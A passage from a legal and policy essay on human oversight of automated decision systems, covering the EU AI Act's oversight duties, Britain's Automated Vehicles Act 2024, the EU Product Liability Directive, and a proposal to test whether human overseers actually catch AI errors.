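A more practical worry is that Green's procedure applies only to the new system. If an algorithm fails review, officials will usually keep deciding without it, and nobody asks them to prove that they decide well. The procedure could therefore preserve a worse process unless the agency also has to compare the two. The review could also become a formality, and a public vote for a bad system would give it far more legitimacy than an official clicking to approve its output. These objections make a lighter procedure sensible for low-stakes tools. When a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom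 or income, Green is right to expect evidence before an agency relies on human oversight.

### Instructions, oversight and training under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight of a high-risk system between its developer and its deployer. Under Article 13, the developer must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well it performs for particular groups of people. A doctor could learn from these instructions that a system is less accurate for patients on dialysis, if the hospital passes the warning on.

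Article 14 requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee a system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness may not help much, since training and instructions have often failed to prevent it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

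Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the developer's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

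The duties fall on organisations, which choose the system and control the overseer's workload. This makes the Act considerably better than a rule that tells a doctor to be careful. But the Act does not explicitly require anyone to measure a detection rate. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring one, or could accept a training certificate and a stop button as enough.

Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14 and Article 22 of the GDPR for treating human involvement too simply, which leaves room for token oversight. They also see an unavoidable trade-off. The more often a person and a machine pass work back and forth, the easier it is to follow how they reached a result, but the harder it is to say who is responsible. On this view, a lone approval button makes it easy to assign responsibility but does little for safety.

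Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The Act also gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, which leaves claims against careless hospitals and doctors to national law.

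### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects some overseers. It lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While such a car drives itself, the person in it who is in a position to take over, called the "user-in-charge", does not commit a driving offence because of how it drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for the driving, and regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge still has duties that do not depend on who is driving, such as having insurance.

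The immunity ends if the car issues a "transition demand" and the time allowed for taking over runs out. The user is then responsible for the driving again. A short deadline could turn the user into a moral crumple zone, so the Act requires that users have enough time to take over and that the car deal safely with a user who does not respond. The time needed depends on what people do in such cars, so regulators would need to test it with users who have been reading or watching a film.

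Neither Uber's test car nor Tesla's Autopilot would qualify for authorisation, because both needed a person to watch the road. People who supervise such systems therefore get no immunity, even though their monitoring job is harder. The Act does help them by making it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to make drivers wrongly think it can drive itself. A company must either take responsibility for the driving or make clear that the driver keeps it.

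The immunity covers criminal offences. For injuries, a 2018 law makes the car's insurer compensate the victim first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove whether the person or the software was at fault. The government has been aiming to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Liability that a contract cannot remove

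The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even without proof of carelessness. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

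The directive also covers harm with two causes. Suppose a defective system recommends the wrong dose, a doctor carelessly approves it, and the patient suffers €1 million of harm. The developer owes the patient the full amount, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability. The developer can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the developer when it bought the system, it may end up paying everything, because the directive protects the patient, but not the hospital, from the contract.

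The result can differ when the overseer is also the victim. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a driver who ignored warnings and crashed could recover less than a pedestrian hit by the same car.

Victims still have to prove a defect, and one wrong recommendation is not enough, since nobody can expect a system to be right every time. But the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's duties take effect, a developer that neglects Article 14 could find it harder to blame the doctor.

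The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It would not help OQ, who was refused a loan, or someone who spent longer in prison because of a faulty score.

### Requiring proof that overseers catch errors

Lauren Willis, the law professor who called disclosure a fig leaf, proposes making companies show that their notices work in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Financial firms would have to pay independent testers to question random samples of their customers about a product's costs, benefits and risks while the customers were deciding. Firms could use a cartoon, a phone call or a simpler product, as long as their customers understood.

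Regulators already use this approach elsewhere. They limit what a factory may emit and let the owner choose the filter. To sell a medicine without a prescription, American drug companies must show, after a limited release, that buyers understood the directions.

The proposal adapts well to people who oversee AI systems.

| Willis's rule for consumer finance | Possible rule for AI oversight |
|---|---|
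| Test real customers, not volunteers in a laboratory | Test doctors on ordinary shifts |
| Measure what customers understand, not what the firm disclosed | Measure detection and false rejection rates |
| The firm pays for the tests | The developer and deployer pay |
| Test again as conditions change | Test again after updates or changes in workload |

Willis doubts that understanding is always the right target, because customers can understand a product and still choose badly, or choose well without understanding it. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* she therefore also allows a test of whether people use products that suit them. The suitability test is the better model for overseers, since a doctor might pass a quiz about an explanation and still miss the underlying error.

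As one possible sanction, Willis suggests that regulators could bar firms from enforcing harsh terms unless the firms prove that customers understood them. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend articles, calls refusing to enforce misunderstood terms her "most elegant remedy". Similarly, a court could refuse to let a developer or hospital use a doctor's sign-off as a defence unless tests had shown that such sign-offs catch errors. Without such tests, the doctor's approval would still be a step in the process, but it would not reduce the organisation's liability.

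A pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose a regulator requires the entire 95% confidence interval for the detection rate to be above 70%. If a hospital planted 50 errors, its doctors would have to catch 42 of them (84%). With 200 planted errors, 153 (76.5%) would be enough. The regulator would also need to limit false rejections. A small clinic could not plant 200 errors without disrupting its work, so the developer might have to pool results from many sites. Pooling would make testing practical, but good results from well-staffed hospitals could hide poor ones from a clinic where doctors have no time.

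Independent testers could keep changing the planted errors so that overseers do not learn to recognise them. For low-stakes systems, this testing would probably cost more than it saved.

Hospitals could also use test results against individual doctors. A hospital that could show its doctors catch 84% of errors might argue that any doctor who missed one had been careless. But an 84% catch rate also means that its doctors, working under normal conditions, miss about one error in six, so a single miss would be weak evidence of carelessness.
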